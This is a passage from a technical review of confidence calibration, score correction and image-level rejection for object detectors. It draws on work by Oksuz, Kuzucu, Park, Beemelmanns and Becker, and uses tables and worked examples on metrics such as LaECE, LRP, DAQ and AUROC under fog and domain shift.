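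| 0.88 to 0.92 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.28 to 0.32 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The LaECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.188, or 18.8%. The D-ECE of the same boxes is only 10%, because it does not measure how loosely the boxes in the upper bin fit their objects.

Multiplying precision by IoU loses some information. A score of 0.6 could be accurate for a group of boxes that are nearly all correct but fit loosely, or for a group in which a third are false and the rest fit almost perfectly. A program that plans braking should probably treat these two cases differently.

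### Worthless boxes that lower the error

A calibration error averaged over boxes depends on which boxes the evaluator includes. Post-processing can even reverse its direction. In *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), Faster R-CNN, a widely used older detector, gave object probabilities that were too low in the raw output and too high after post-processing.

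Evaluators on COCO usually keep up to 100 boxes per image, although an image has only about seven labelled objects. One detector, ATSS, still had 86 boxes per image after post-processing. Oksuz and colleagues tested how surplus boxes affect the calibration error by filling the unused places with one-pixel dummy boxes, each with a random class and a score of zero. Zero is the correct score for a dummy box because it cannot match any object.

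In the two-bin example, adding 100 dummy boxes would halve the weight of the real ones and cut the LaECE from 18.8% to 9.4%. In the experiment, LaECE also fell as the limit rose to 300 and then 500 boxes per image, while AP stayed the same. Dummy boxes rank last and match no objects, so they cannot change AP, which is the area under the precision-recall curve. A developer could therefore make a detector appear better calibrated by adding dummy boxes.

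To prevent this, Oksuz and colleagues remove low-scoring boxes before using the detector. They choose the threshold that minimises the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which does penalise surplus boxes. LRP adds the number of false boxes, the number of missed objects and a localisation error between 0 and 1 for each correct box. It divides this sum by the total number of false boxes, missed objects and correct boxes. If a detector finds 8 of 10 objects with an average localisation error of 0.25 and adds 2 false boxes, its LRP is (2 + 2 + 8 × 0.25)/12, or 50%. The best threshold was about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, and each left about six boxes per image.

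### Correcting scores after training

Post-hoc calibration corrects a detector's scores without retraining the detector. Engineers run the detector on labelled validation images and record each box's score and a target, which is the IoU if the box is correct and 0 if it is false. They then fit a separate function for each class to predict the target from the score. This directly reduces LaECE because the average target in a bin equals precision times mean IoU, the value LaECE compares with the bin's average score.

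Linear regression fits a straight line to these pairs. Isotonic regression fits a function that can take any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises. Suppose four boxes with scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have targets of 0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. The target falls from 0.7 to 0.5 between the second and third boxes, so isotonic regression replaces both values with their average, 0.6. A new box with a score of 0.9 gets a corrected score of 0.8. As long as the fitted function doesn't fall, the correction never reverses the order of two boxes of the same class, so AP changes little.

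Oksuz and colleagues fitted corrections on COCO and tested them on 45,000 images of the same classes from another dataset, Objects365. For Faster R-CNN, linear regression reduced LaECE from 43.3% to 17.7%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 16.9%. For ATSS, LaECE rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.8% with linear regression and 16.7% with isotonic regression. ATSS already multiplies its class score by an estimate of how well the box fits, which is close to what LaECE measures, so there was little to correct.

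That result does not hold for ATSS on all data. When ATSS was trained on one driving dataset, nuImages, and tested on another, BDD100K, linear regression reduced its error from 16.8% to 9.0%. In all these tests, LRP changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Faults in earlier comparisons

Another approach is to add a calibration term to the detector's training loss. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) reported that its training method had lower calibration errors than strong baselines on both familiar and new kinds of images. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) re-examined such comparisons and found that they had put post-hoc corrections at a disadvantage.

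Earlier studies fitted the post-hoc correction on images from a different dataset. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on Objects365, it raised the D-ECE of the detector D-DETR on COCO from 12.8% to 14.2%. Fitting it on COCO reduced the error to 1.3%. Cal-DETR, the best of the methods that change training, had an error of 8.7%.

Some of the uncorrected detectors were also poorly trained. Earlier studies trained D-DETR on Cityscapes with settings meant for COCO, which has about 40 times as many training images. With longer training and larger images, D-DETR's D-ECE fell from 13.8% to 2.9%, lower than the 4.0% for Cal-DETR trained the same way.

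The usual protocol also calculates AP from the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, but D-ECE only from boxes that score above 0.3. In one comparison on COCO, Cal-DETR had the lowest D-ECE only at that threshold. At every other threshold tested, temperature scaling, a correction with a single adjustable constant, had a much lower D-ECE.

*Beyond Classification* averages the error over ten IoU thresholds, which creates a different problem. A box with an IoU of 0.6 and a score of p is correct at a threshold of 0.5, where its error is 1 − p, but false at a threshold of 0.75, where its error is p. The average of these two errors is 0.5 whatever the score, so this measure does not favour any score over another.

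Kuzucu and colleagues also criticise the LaECE protocol, although Oksuz and Dokania worked on both papers. Its "in-distribution" test images for COCO models come from Objects365, so the test already includes a domain shift. LaECE also requires a score of 0 for every box below the IoU threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, two boxes around cars with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48 have ideal scores of 0.74 and 0, even though the second box shows roughly where a car is.

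Their replacement, LaECE₀, has no such threshold, so the ideal scores are 0.74 and 0.48. They report it with LRP, choose the score threshold for each detector and class on validation images, and test on both original-source and shifted images. They also introduce a stricter measure, LaACE₀, which averages the absolute difference between score and IoU over individual boxes. If two boxes both score 0.6 and have IoUs of 0.4 and 0.8, LaECE₀ is zero because their average IoU is also 0.6, but LaACE₀ is 0.2.

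In tests of 14 detectors on COCO, LaECE₀ ranged from 10.6% to 34.4% before isotonic regression and from 6.7% to 8.9% after it. The improvement for individual boxes was smaller. For D-DETR, LaECE₀ fell from 12.7% to 7.7%, but LaACE₀ fell only from 27.1% to 23.1%, so a box's corrected score still differed from its IoU by an average of 23 percentage points.

IoU also penalises small position errors heavily when objects are tiny. A box 6 pixels square that is 2 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 0.5, while the same error on a box 60 pixels square leaves an IoU of 0.94. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of people in infrared drone images, argues that IoU fails as a training target at this scale. It accepts that post-hoc correction beats earlier training methods, but argues that rescaling scores afterwards cannot make up for training with the wrong target. It instead uses a similarity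 measure that does not depend on object size.

### Corrected scores in fog

A post-hoc correction captures the relation between score and IoU on the validation images, so it may no longer be right if that relation changes in new conditions. Kuzucu and colleagues tested this by fitting isotonic regression for D-DETR on ordinary images and applying it to shifted ones. Lower values are better for both measures in the table.

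| Test images | LaECE₀ before | LaECE₀ after | LRP before | LRP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7% | 7.7% | 57.3% | 57.2% |
| COCO with artificial corruption | 14.6% | 10.7% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Objects365 | 16.4% | 17.2% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Cityscapes | 20.3% | 9.0% | 57.2% | 56.8% |
| Cityscapes with artificial corruption | 21.4% | 16.4% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 18.5% | 10.0% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

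The foggy images show the same streets as the clear ones, with visibility reduced to 600, 300 or 150 metres. The correction worked almost as well on them as on clear images. With the other corruptions, such as blur and noise, the correction kept less than half of its benefit on Cityscapes. On Objects365, it made LaECE₀ slightly worse, although LaACE₀ improved from 35.8% to 33.3%.

Oksuz and colleagues' earlier results on Objects365 are consistent with this. Their correction greatly improved the scores of Faster R-CNN but barely changed those of D-DETR, whose LaECE went from 15.9% to 15.7%. If scores are far too high on both the old and the new images, any correction that lowers them will probably help. Finer adjustments seem less likely to carry over to the new images.

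In fog, the correction repaired the confidence scores but did not restore the detector's accuracy, because changing a score cannot move a box closer to its object or add a box around a missed pedestrian. LRP was 12 percentage points worse than on clear images, with or without the correction. Similarly, when Oksuz and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on corrupted images, correcting the scores lowered LaECE from 43.9% to 18.1% but left LRP at 84.7%.

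Correcting scores can increase the number of missed objects if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a correction lowers the scores of boxes around real pedestrians from 0.7 to a more accurate 0.4. A system that ignores boxes scoring below 0.5 will then miss these pedestrians. Kuzucu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a new threshold after the correction. However, they choose it on ordinary validation images, and the best threshold in fog may be different.

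### Two kinds of low score in detection transformers

D-DETR and Cal-DETR are detection transformers, which output a fixed number of predictions for each image, usually several hundred. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and the loss penalises any unpaired prediction that does not report "background". *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) analyses how this training affects the confidence scores.

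They prove that, for a single object, the loss is lowest when one prediction gives the object's true class probabilities and all the others give background a probability of 1. This assumes that it is certain which prediction is paired with the object. If a prediction has only a probability P of being paired with the object, its best total probability for the object classes is P / (P + w(1 − P)), where w is the weight of background errors in the loss. When P is 0.5 and w is 0.1, a typical value, this total is 0.91. It is higher than P because the loss gives less weight to background errors.

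In experiments on COCO, the unpaired predictions had scores close to zero, but many of their boxes fitted real objects well. A low score can therefore mean that the detector is uncertain about an object, such as a person pictured on a billboard, or that the box is a surplus one around a pedestrian in plain view. A system cannot distinguish these cases without the true boxes, so its calibration depends partly on the rule it uses to select predictions.

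Common measures are a poor guide to choosing a score threshold. When Park and colleagues varied the threshold, the calibration errors D-ECE and LaECE₀ were lowest near 1, where almost no boxes remain, because neither measure counts missed objects. Average precision (AP) was highest near 0, where all the surplus boxes remain.

A proposed object-level calibration error averages over real objects instead of boxes. For each object, it takes the mean class probabilities of all the boxes that the system keeps and that overlap the object enough, then sums the squared differences from the correct answer. Suppose a pedestrian has one box with a probability of 0.9 for "person" and a surplus box with 0.1, with the remaining probability in each box assigned to background. The error is 0.01 if the system keeps only the first box, 0.25 if it keeps both and 1 if it keeps neither. For Cal-DETR on COCO, the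 lowest error came at a threshold of about 0.3. However, the measure does not count false alarms, such as a confident box around a lamppost, because they do not overlap any labelled object.

Park and colleagues measured how informative the scores remain after a shift, though they did not test whether a post-hoc correction still works after one. For each image, they took the mean score of the boxes above the threshold and subtracted a multiple of the mean score of those below it. They then correlated this value with the detector's AP on each image. For four transformers trained on COCO, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.66 on COCO, 0.36 to 0.44 on Cityscapes, and 0.28 to 0.35 on foggy Cityscapes. In fog, this value therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in AP between images.

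Using the true boxes to identify the paired predictions still gave a correlation between 0.61 and 0.67 in fog. The predictions still contained much of the information about reliability, but a deployed system has no true boxes for selecting the right predictions.

### Adjusting confidence by feature density

An ordinary post-hoc correction makes the same change to all boxes with the same class and score, however unusual the image. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) developed a correction that also depends on how closely each detected object resembles the training data. They applied it to two 3D detectors, which locate objects in space instead of in the image. PETR uses six camera images, and SECOND uses LiDAR.

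These detectors represent each possible object as a list of 256 numbers, called a query. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted a probability density model to the queries of correctly detected training objects. A new query has a higher density if it resembles more of these training queries. They then fitted isotonic regression to a weighted sum of each box's score and density. If two boxes both have a score of 0.8, the one with the lower density can therefore get a lower corrected score.

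They fitted the corrections on ordinary data from the nuScenes driving dataset and tested them on ten types of artificial corruption at three severity levels. In a separate experiment, they trained and calibrated PETR on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore. The table gives D-ECE with a separate correction for each class. A box counts as correct here if its centre is close enough to the real object's centre.

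| Detector and test data | No correction | Isotonic | Isotonic with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR, ordinary | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| PETR, corrupted | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| PETR, Boston to Singapore | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| SECOND, ordinary | 15.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| SECOND, corrupted | 22.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |

On corrupted data, ordinary isotonic regression produced almost all of the improvement, and density added only 0.2 percentage points. Beemelmanns and colleagues report that standard corrections leave the error on corrupted data close to that of the uncorrected detector. This is true when all classes share one correction, which gave PETR an error of 12.0%, but not when each class has its own. Even with density, the error on corrupted data was more than twice that on ordinary data.

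Density helped more with localisation-aware error, which it reduced on corrupted data from 24.3% to 22.2% for PETR and from 11.1% to 9.3% for SECOND. It also helped more in the move to Singapore. That move is a domain shift in the sense used here, because the detector looks for the same classes in both cities, although Beemelmanns and colleagues call it a semantic shift.

Adding density to the correction barely affected detection accuracy. On ordinary data, PETR's mean AP rose from 38.3% to 38.4%, and SECOND's fell from 54.5% to 54.4%.

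## Self-aware object detection: accepting or rejecting an image

A detector with wider boxes or corrected scores still returns a result for every image, even one that shows nothing it has learned to find. In 2023, Oksuz and colleagues, then at the British self-driving company Five AI, proposed self-aware object detection, a task in which the detector must either accept each image and return boxes with calibrated confidence scores, or reject it and return no boxes. The detector must also stay accurate when the images' appearance changes. Earlier studies had tested calibration, domain shift and OOD detection separately, and this was the first evaluation to combine them.

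### Test images and required decisions

The evaluation has a general version and a driving version. In the general version, the detector is trained on the 80 classes of COCO and tested on photographs from Objects365. In the driving version, it is trained to find pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles in nuImages and tested on BDD100K. Each version has 45,000 test images with at least one object of a known class. Oksuz and colleagues call these images in-distribution (ID) even though they come from a different dataset than the training images. They changed the dataset deliberately because a real system is also used in new places and with new cameras.

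They made three corrupted copies of every ID image, at severities 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. Each copy has one corruption chosen at random from 15 types, such as fog, motion blur or pixel noise.

Both versions use the same set of about 110,000 OOD images, none of which contains a known object. Of these, 46,470 show house numbers and 28,768 show animals such as insects, reptiles and fish. The other 35,190 come from Objects365 and show things such as guitars, lamps and deer. Earlier OOD tests for detectors used only one or two thousand images.

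The table gives the required decision for each group and the average precision (AP) of Faster R-CNN in the general version, averaged over IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Test images | Number | Required decision | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, clean | 45,000 | Accept | 27.0 |
| ID, severity 1 | 45,000 | Accept | 20.3 |
| ID, severity 3 | 45,000 | Accept | 12.8 |
| ID, severity 5 | 45,000 | Accept or reject | 6.9 |
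| OOD | 110,000 | Reject | – |

If the detector rejects an image it should accept, the evaluation counts every object in the image as missed. The detector must reject out-of-distribution (OOD) images because any box it draws on them is wrong by definition.

The most severe corruptions can remove the evidence a detector needs, as in the examples from Oksuz and colleagues where some cars and birds are no longer visible. Rejecting an image can then be the correct decision, so the detector is not penalised for it. But some of these images still contain visible objects, so the detector may also accept them, and its boxes then count towards the score.

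The required decisions depend on what an image contains and how it was made, regardless of how well the detector performs on it. Faster R-CNN has an AP of 39.9 on COCO's validation images and less than a third of that on images corrupted at severity 3, yet it must accept those too. In the driving version, its AP falls from 55.0 on nuImages to 23.2 on clean BDD100K images. An engineer who had validated the detector only on nuImages might want it to reject many BDD100K images, but the evaluation would count each rejection as an error. The task therefore does not directly test whether a detector can recognise inputs outside its validated conditions.

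### From box scores to an image score

Oksuz and colleagues also built a baseline that can turn any trained detector into a self-aware one. It calculates an image's uncertainty by subtracting each of the three highest box confidence scores from 1 and averaging the results. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image. Otherwise, it removes low-scoring boxes and corrects the remaining scores by linear regression, as described in the previous section.

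In the street image from the opening section, the three boxes have scores of 0.72, 0.60 and 0.35, so the uncertainty is (0.28 + 0.40 + 0.65)/3, or 0.44. In an example from Oksuz and colleagues' conference slides, a driving detector returns three "vehicle" boxes with scores of 0.45, 0.11 and 0.06, which gives an uncertainty of 0.79. A threshold of 0.6 would accept the first image and reject the second. The box around the lamppost helps to get the street image accepted, because the calculation uses only the scores and a false alarm counts as much as a real pedestrian with the same score.

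Averaging the uncertainties of only the top few boxes works much better than averaging over all of them. For Faster R-CNN in the general version, the AUROC between clean ID images and OOD images was 94.1% with the top three boxes, 94.4% with the top two and 93.8% with only the top one, but 84.1% with all the boxes. Adding up the uncertainties of all the boxes gave 20.9%, which is far worse than chance. Oksuz and colleagues attribute these poor results to the many weak boxes, up to 100 in an image with only a few objects. A sum also grows with the number of boxes, so a busy but ordinary street can have a higher total uncertainty than a photograph of a house number.

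Park and colleagues found a similar effect in detection transformers. The average of the 100 highest scores in each COCO image had a correlation of about −0.6 with the detector's AP on that image, so a higher average tended to mean worse detection. They explain that the scores of the surplus predictions rise when the detector is uncertain about an object.

Oksuz and colleagues also compared other measures of uncertainty. The entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when a detector spreads its probability over many classes, gave an AUROC of 92.6% for Faster R-CNN. Two versions of the detector also predict how uncertain each box's position is, but these estimates gave an AUROC of only 85% to 88%. The simplest measure, one minus the confidence score, was the best for most of the detectors.

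### How well the image score separates ID from OOD

The results differ greatly between the three kinds of OOD image, which the overall figures do not show. The table gives the AUROC for each kind, in per cent. RS R-CNN is a variant of Faster R-CNN trained with a different loss, and ATSS and D-DETR are the detectors from the previous section.

| Detector and version | Objects365 | Animals | House numbers | All OOD images |
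|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, general | 83.7 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 94.1 |
| RS R-CNN, general | 85.6 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 94.8 |
| ATSS, general | 84.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 94.2 |
| D-DETR, general | 85.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 95.2 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| ATSS, driving | 95.0 | 97.3 | 99.7 | 97.7 |

The last column averages the other three, weighted by the number of images, so it depends on the mix that Oksuz and colleagues chose. House numbers make up 42% of the OOD set and should be easy for almost any method. Without them, the overall figure for Faster R-CNN in the general version would be 90% instead of 94%.

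The Objects365 column is the most informative for the general version because its ID and OOD test images come from the same dataset, so they differ mainly in which objects they show. An AUROC of 84% to 86% means the detector ranks about one in every six or seven pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order.

The driving detectors reach 95% on the same Objects365 images, probably because a photograph of, for example, a guitar looks nothing like a road. Few of the OOD images are likely to resemble what a car's camera records. The overall result of about 97% is therefore weak evidence that a driving detector would reject images of an unfamiliar road, or of an unfamiliar object on a familiar road.

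Oksuz and colleagues conclude that detectors are "inherently strong OOD detectors" and attribute this to how they are trained. During training, a detector processes many candidate regions in each image, and those that match no object can outnumber the others by about a thousand to one. The classifier learns to give all these unmatched regions a low score. It is therefore trained on far more examples of "nothing of interest" than an ordinary image classifier, which must give every training image one of its known labels. This should keep it from assigning very high confidence to unfamiliar things.

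Their results for position uncertainty fit this account. A detector learns to estimate box positions only from regions that match an object, and the position estimates separated ID from OOD images less well than the class scores did. But they did not train a detector with fewer background regions to see whether its AUROC fell, so the explanation is still untested.

The explanation also suggests a limit, since a kind of object that never appeared in the training images might get a higher score than a lamp or a hat. COCO has no class for lamps or hats, but its photographs contain plenty of them, and the detector learned to treat them as background. A low score on a photograph of a lamp may reflect this training.

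### Setting the threshold with blanked-out objects

A good ranking is of little use without a threshold, and choosing a threshold normally requires both ID and OOD images. The validation images are all ID. Collecting OOD images would mean deciding which kinds to include, and a threshold that works for house numbers may not work for guitars.

Oksuz and colleagues instead made substitutes from the validation images by setting every pixel inside the labelled boxes to zero (black). The baseline's uncertainty depends only on the boxes the detector finds, and the detector should find few confident boxes once the objects are gone. The researchers then chose the threshold that best separated the original images from the edited copies.

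For comparison, they tried the threshold that accepts 95% of the ordinary validation images, which can also be set without OOD images. The table gives the results on the test images.

| Detector and version | Threshold from | ID accepted | OOD rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, general | 95% rule | 98.5% | 72.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, general | Blanked-out images | 94.7% | 81.6% |
| D-DETR, general | 95% rule | 97.2% | 76.8% |
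| D-DETR, general | Blanked-out images | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 95% rule | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | Blanked-out images | 94.1% | 88.2% |
| ATSS, driving | 95% rule | 96.7% | 73.5% |
| ATSS, driving | Blanked-out images | 95.9% | 77.6% |

In every case, blanking out the objects made the system reject a larger share of OOD images, but also more ID images. With the better threshold, Faster R-CNN in the general version still accepted about 20,000 of the 110,000 OOD images and rejected about 2,400 of the 45,000 ID images. Most of the false acceptances were probably among the Objects365 images, which are the hardest to rank. If all of them were, the system accepted 58% of those images.

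The results for ATSS in the driving version suggest that blanked-out images can produce a threshold that is too lenient. ATSS ranked the images slightly better than Faster R-CNN (AUROC of 97.7% versus 97.3%), but it rejected only 77.6% of the OOD images. A stricter threshold would probably have rejected many more while still accepting most ID images. Perhaps ATSS scores black rectangles differently from real photographs without known objects.

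There are two reasons to expect such differences. Blanking out objects leaves the rest of the street visible, and a tall black rectangle on a pavement may look enough like a pedestrian to get a moderate score. Annotators also leave some objects unlabelled, so a blanked-out image may still contain a real car, which the detector will detect with high confidence. Both effects raise the scores on the blanked-out images and would shift the threshold towards rejecting too many images.

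The threshold could also be too lenient for unknown objects that resemble known ones, which is a more dangerous error. A detector trained on COCO has classes for horses and cows, and it might label a deer "horse" with high confidence. Blanking only imitates the absence of known objects, so the black rectangles don't reproduce that mistake. The method also doesn't show where to set the threshold in fog, because the blanked images are as sharp as the originals.

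### Combining rejection, calibration and accuracy in one score

To choose the threshold and to evaluate the result, Oksuz and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which combines the two rates in the table above. The text of the paper defines it as the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the false positive rate. This must be a slip, because a perfect monitor has a false positive rate of zero and would score zero. The slides by Oksuz and colleagues give the second rate as the true negative rate, the share of OOD images that the system rejects, and the published figures agree. For Faster R-CNN in the general version, the harmonic mean of 94.7 and 81.6 is

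2 × 94.7 × 81.6 / (94.7 + 81.6) = 87.7,

which is the balanced accuracy in the paper. With the false positive rate of 18.4, the result would have been 30.8.

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs. A system that accepts every image has rates of 100% and 0%, which have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of zero.

The second measure, in-distribution quality (IDQ), is the harmonic mean of 1 − LRP and 1 − LaECE on the clean ID images. LRP and LaECE are the detection and calibration errors from the previous section. D-DETR in the general version had an LRP of 72.3% and a LaECE of 16.4%, so its IDQ is the harmonic mean of 27.7 and 83.6, about 41.7. The same calculation on the corrupted images gives 29.6.

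The final score, Detection Awareness Quality (DAQ), is the harmonic mean of the balanced accuracy and the two IDQ values. D-DETR had the best score in the general version:

DAQ = 3 / (1/88.9 + 1/41.7 + 1/29.6) = 3 / (0.0112 + 0.0240 + 0.0338) = 43.5.

| Detector and version | Balanced accuracy | IDQ, clean | IDQ, corrupted | DAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, general | 87.7 | 38.5 | 26.2 | 39.7 |
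| RS R-CNN, general | 88.9 | 39.7 | 27.5 | 41.2 |
| ATSS, general | 87.8 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 41.4 |
| D-DETR, general | 88.9 | 41.7 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 91.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 43.0 |
| ATSS, driving | 85.8 | 43.5 | 30.8 | 44.7 |

Oksuz and colleagues consider 43.5 unconvincing and advise extra care when using such detectors in safety-critical applications. But the low score mostly reflects poor detection, with rejection errors contributing little. If D-DETR had rejected every OOD image and accepted every ID image, with its IDQ values unchanged, its DAQ would have risen only to 44.3. Perfect calibration as well would have raised it to 45.7. Halving its LRP on both clean and corrupted images, with nothing else changed, would have raised the DAQ to about 76.

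DAQ is therefore a poor guide to which detector is best at refusing images. In the driving version, ATSS has the higher DAQ, although it accepted 22% of the OOD images and Faster R-CNN accepted only 12%. Oksuz and colleagues' improvements to Faster R-CNN show the same problem. Replacing the 95% rule with the threshold from blanked-out images cut the detector's false acceptances from 28% to 18% of the OOD images, but added only 0.6 points to its DAQ. A larger and more flexible feature network added 6.2 points to DAQ, although balanced accuracy fell slightly. The two rates, viewed separately, are a better guide to rejection.

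Detection is poor mostly because the detector misses objects. On the clean driving images, Faster R-CNN missed an average of 58% of the objects in each class, while only 13% of its boxes were false. Some of the missed objects were in the 6% of images it rejected. On the corrupted images, it missed 75%. The evaluation was lenient about position, since a box needed an IoU of only 0.1 to count as correct.

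One cause is the confidence threshold for individual boxes, which Oksuz and colleagues set on nuImages and then used on BDD100K. They found that the best thresholds differed between the two datasets, especially for bicycles. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a threshold carried over to new conditions does not guarantee any particular miss rate there. A car with this system would accept nearly all the BDD100K images and then miss more than half of the objects in them.

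### Why the decision covers the whole image

Earlier OOD tests for detectors scored individual boxes, but Oksuz and colleagues argue that nobody can tell which boxes are OOD without labelling every pixel of the training images. An object outside the known classes may be new to the detector, or it may have appeared unlabelled in the background of many training images.

They illustrate the problem with a flag that appears in both the ID and OOD halves of an earlier test. "Flag" was not a known class, but one image with a flag counted as ID because it also contained a known object, while the other counted as OOD because it did not. The test classed every box the same way as its image, so a box around a flag could be either ID or OOD. Whether an image contains a known object is much clearer and can be determined from the labels.

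The clearer definition leaves out the case that probably matters most on a road. Deer are among the object types in the OOD set, so the detector must reject a photograph of a deer alone. If the photograph also shows a car, it contains a known object, so it counts as ID and the detector must accept it. The detector can then get a perfect score by finding the car and drawing no box around the deer. Most scenes in which an unknown animal or a fallen load endangers a car also contain other vehicles or pedestrians, so the correct decision in this evaluation is to accept those scenes.

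Rejecting such scenes would not be a good solution either, because the system would lose its correct boxes around the other road users. An image-level decision can only keep or discard all the boxes together, so other researchers still test individual boxes despite the problem of definition.

An empty road causes the opposite problem. On a clear day with no other road users in sight, a driving detector has no objects to detect with confidence, so the baseline would probably reject the image even though the scene is easy. It can also reject an image with a single pedestrian. If the pedestrian's box scores 0.95 and two stray boxes score 0.06 and 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.65, which exceeds a threshold of 0.6. The evaluation cannot measure how often the system rejects empty roads, because every ID image contains at least one known object. Oksuz and colleagues also removed images without objects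 from the ordinary validation images before choosing the threshold.

In the general version, they also excluded images with any of 25 ambiguous object types, such as vans, rickshaws, and flasks, which might count as bottles. This avoids arguments about the labels, but a deployed detector would still encounter these objects, which are probably among the hardest to judge.

### Later definitions of self-awareness

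Later researchers have mostly worked on parts of the task. Kuzucu and colleagues continued the work on calibration (see the previous section). Park and colleagues still give each image one score, but it measures reliability, which they define as how closely the detector's boxes match the true objects in the image. A familiar image with many missed pedestrians would therefore count as unreliable.

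In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) call a detector "self-aware" if it recognises when blur, noise or bad weather has taken an image outside the detector's normal operating range. They argue that out-of-distribution (OOD) methods may flag a sharp image of a new scene but accept a badly degraded image of a familiar one. They also object that confidence scores depend on the image containing something to detect, and in their tests these scores barely distinguished mildly degraded images from clean ones.

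Other methods do not use the detector's output. *LFA* (2026), a study of automated driving, describes systems that look for disagreement between sensors, use a second network to predict the detector's mAP on each frame, or examine the detector's internal features. It favours the last kind and describes confidence scores as often poorly calibrated. The baseline of Oksuz and colleagues may work even with poorly calibrated scores, because it uses the uncorrected scores and needs them only to be higher on ID images than on OOD images. But its threshold will fail if all the scores shift, as in the earlier example of a new camera.

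Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, distinguish three things a monitor might assess: whether the input is unusual, whether the predictions are reliable, and how the detector is performing under the current conditions. They credit the 2023 task with considering robustness, uncertainty, calibration and acceptance together, but count it among the methods used only to decide whether to trust an output. Their own monitor estimates the detector's recall, precision and number of false alarms at every confidence threshold from a single unlabelled image. A system could use this estimate to lower its threshold when it is missing too many objects, instead of only accepting or rejecting the image.

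## Recognising degraded images and likely failures

A detector can succeed on a degraded image and fail on a clean one. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the detector was right on 71% of images with the heaviest artificial fog and wrong on 20% of the ordinary images.

Suppose a monitor rejected every foggy image and accepted every clear one. Of 100 images in heavy fog, it would reject 71 on which the detector was right. Of 100 clear images, it would accept 20 on which the detector was wrong. The 71 rejections are correct if the monitor is meant to enforce validated conditions that exclude fog, but they are mistakes if it is meant to predict the detector's errors.

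### Distance from clean images

Becker and colleagues built a monitor for degradation alone. This small extra network takes the internal features of an ordinary detector as input and leaves the detector unchanged.

A detector processes an image in successive layers. Mild noise or blur mostly affects the early layers, while severe damage also reaches the later ones. The monitor therefore takes features from several depths, six for the detector YOLOv10. It condenses each layer's features into a short list of numbers, giving more weight to the most informative parts of the image. It then combines these lists into a single vector, the embedding, and scales it to length 1.

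To train the monitor, the researchers take two unrelated clean photographs, for example of a kitchen and a street, and damage both with the same sequence of effects, such as blur followed by compression. Training pulls the embeddings of these two images together and pushes them away from the embeddings of images damaged differently. Because the two photographs share little except the damage, the network learns to group images by type of damage rather than content. The researchers call the resulting arrangement a degradation manifold.

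Cropping the central half of a damaged image and enlarging it also provides harder training examples. Enlarging loses some detail, and the result counts as a different kind of damage during training, so the network has to learn small differences in sharpness.

The average embedding of clean training images serves as a prototype. The warning score for a new image is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the prototype. An angle of 10 degrees gives a score of about 0.015, and 60 degrees gives 0.5. Engineers can set the threshold using clean images alone, for example so that the monitor rejects 5% of them. Becker and colleagues warn that a new camera may require a new threshold. The detector takes 4.87 milliseconds per image, and the monitor adds 0.67 milliseconds.

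In the main test, the ID images are unaltered COCO photographs, and the OOD images are copies with artificial damage at five levels of severity. The types of damage only partly overlap with those used in training. The table compares the monitor on YOLOv10 with the best signal from a detector's own output, which is the average confidence of RetinaNet's three highest-scoring boxes. The last two columns give the share of damaged images that each method accepts when it accepts 95% of the clean ones (FPR95).

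| Severity | AUROC, manifold | AUROC, confidence | Damaged images accepted, manifold | Damaged images accepted, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 52.9% | 26% | 90% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 56.9% | 20% | 86% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 61.5% | 21% | 79% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 69.7% | 12% | 67% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 77.7% | 9% | 53% |

No other measure of uncertainty from a detector's output exceeded 77.7% at the worst level. Even BRISQUE, a standard image-quality score that uses only pixels, did better than confidence at every level, with an AUROC of 75% to 83%.

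Much of the manifold's lead over the confidence scores comes from its training on damaged images, which the scores did not have. Becker and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate clean from damaged images, using the same features and training damage, and it reached 85% to 90%. Organising the embeddings by type of damage added three to seven percentage points.

The monitor also fails to detect some degraded images. When the researchers darkened images, its AUROC stayed close to 50% at the first four levels, then jumped to 98% at the fifth. The monitor's score also doesn't reliably measure how bad the damage is. The average score rose at every step in severity for only five of the 19 types of corruption in one set, and for some types of noise and blur the score tended to fall as the damage got worse.

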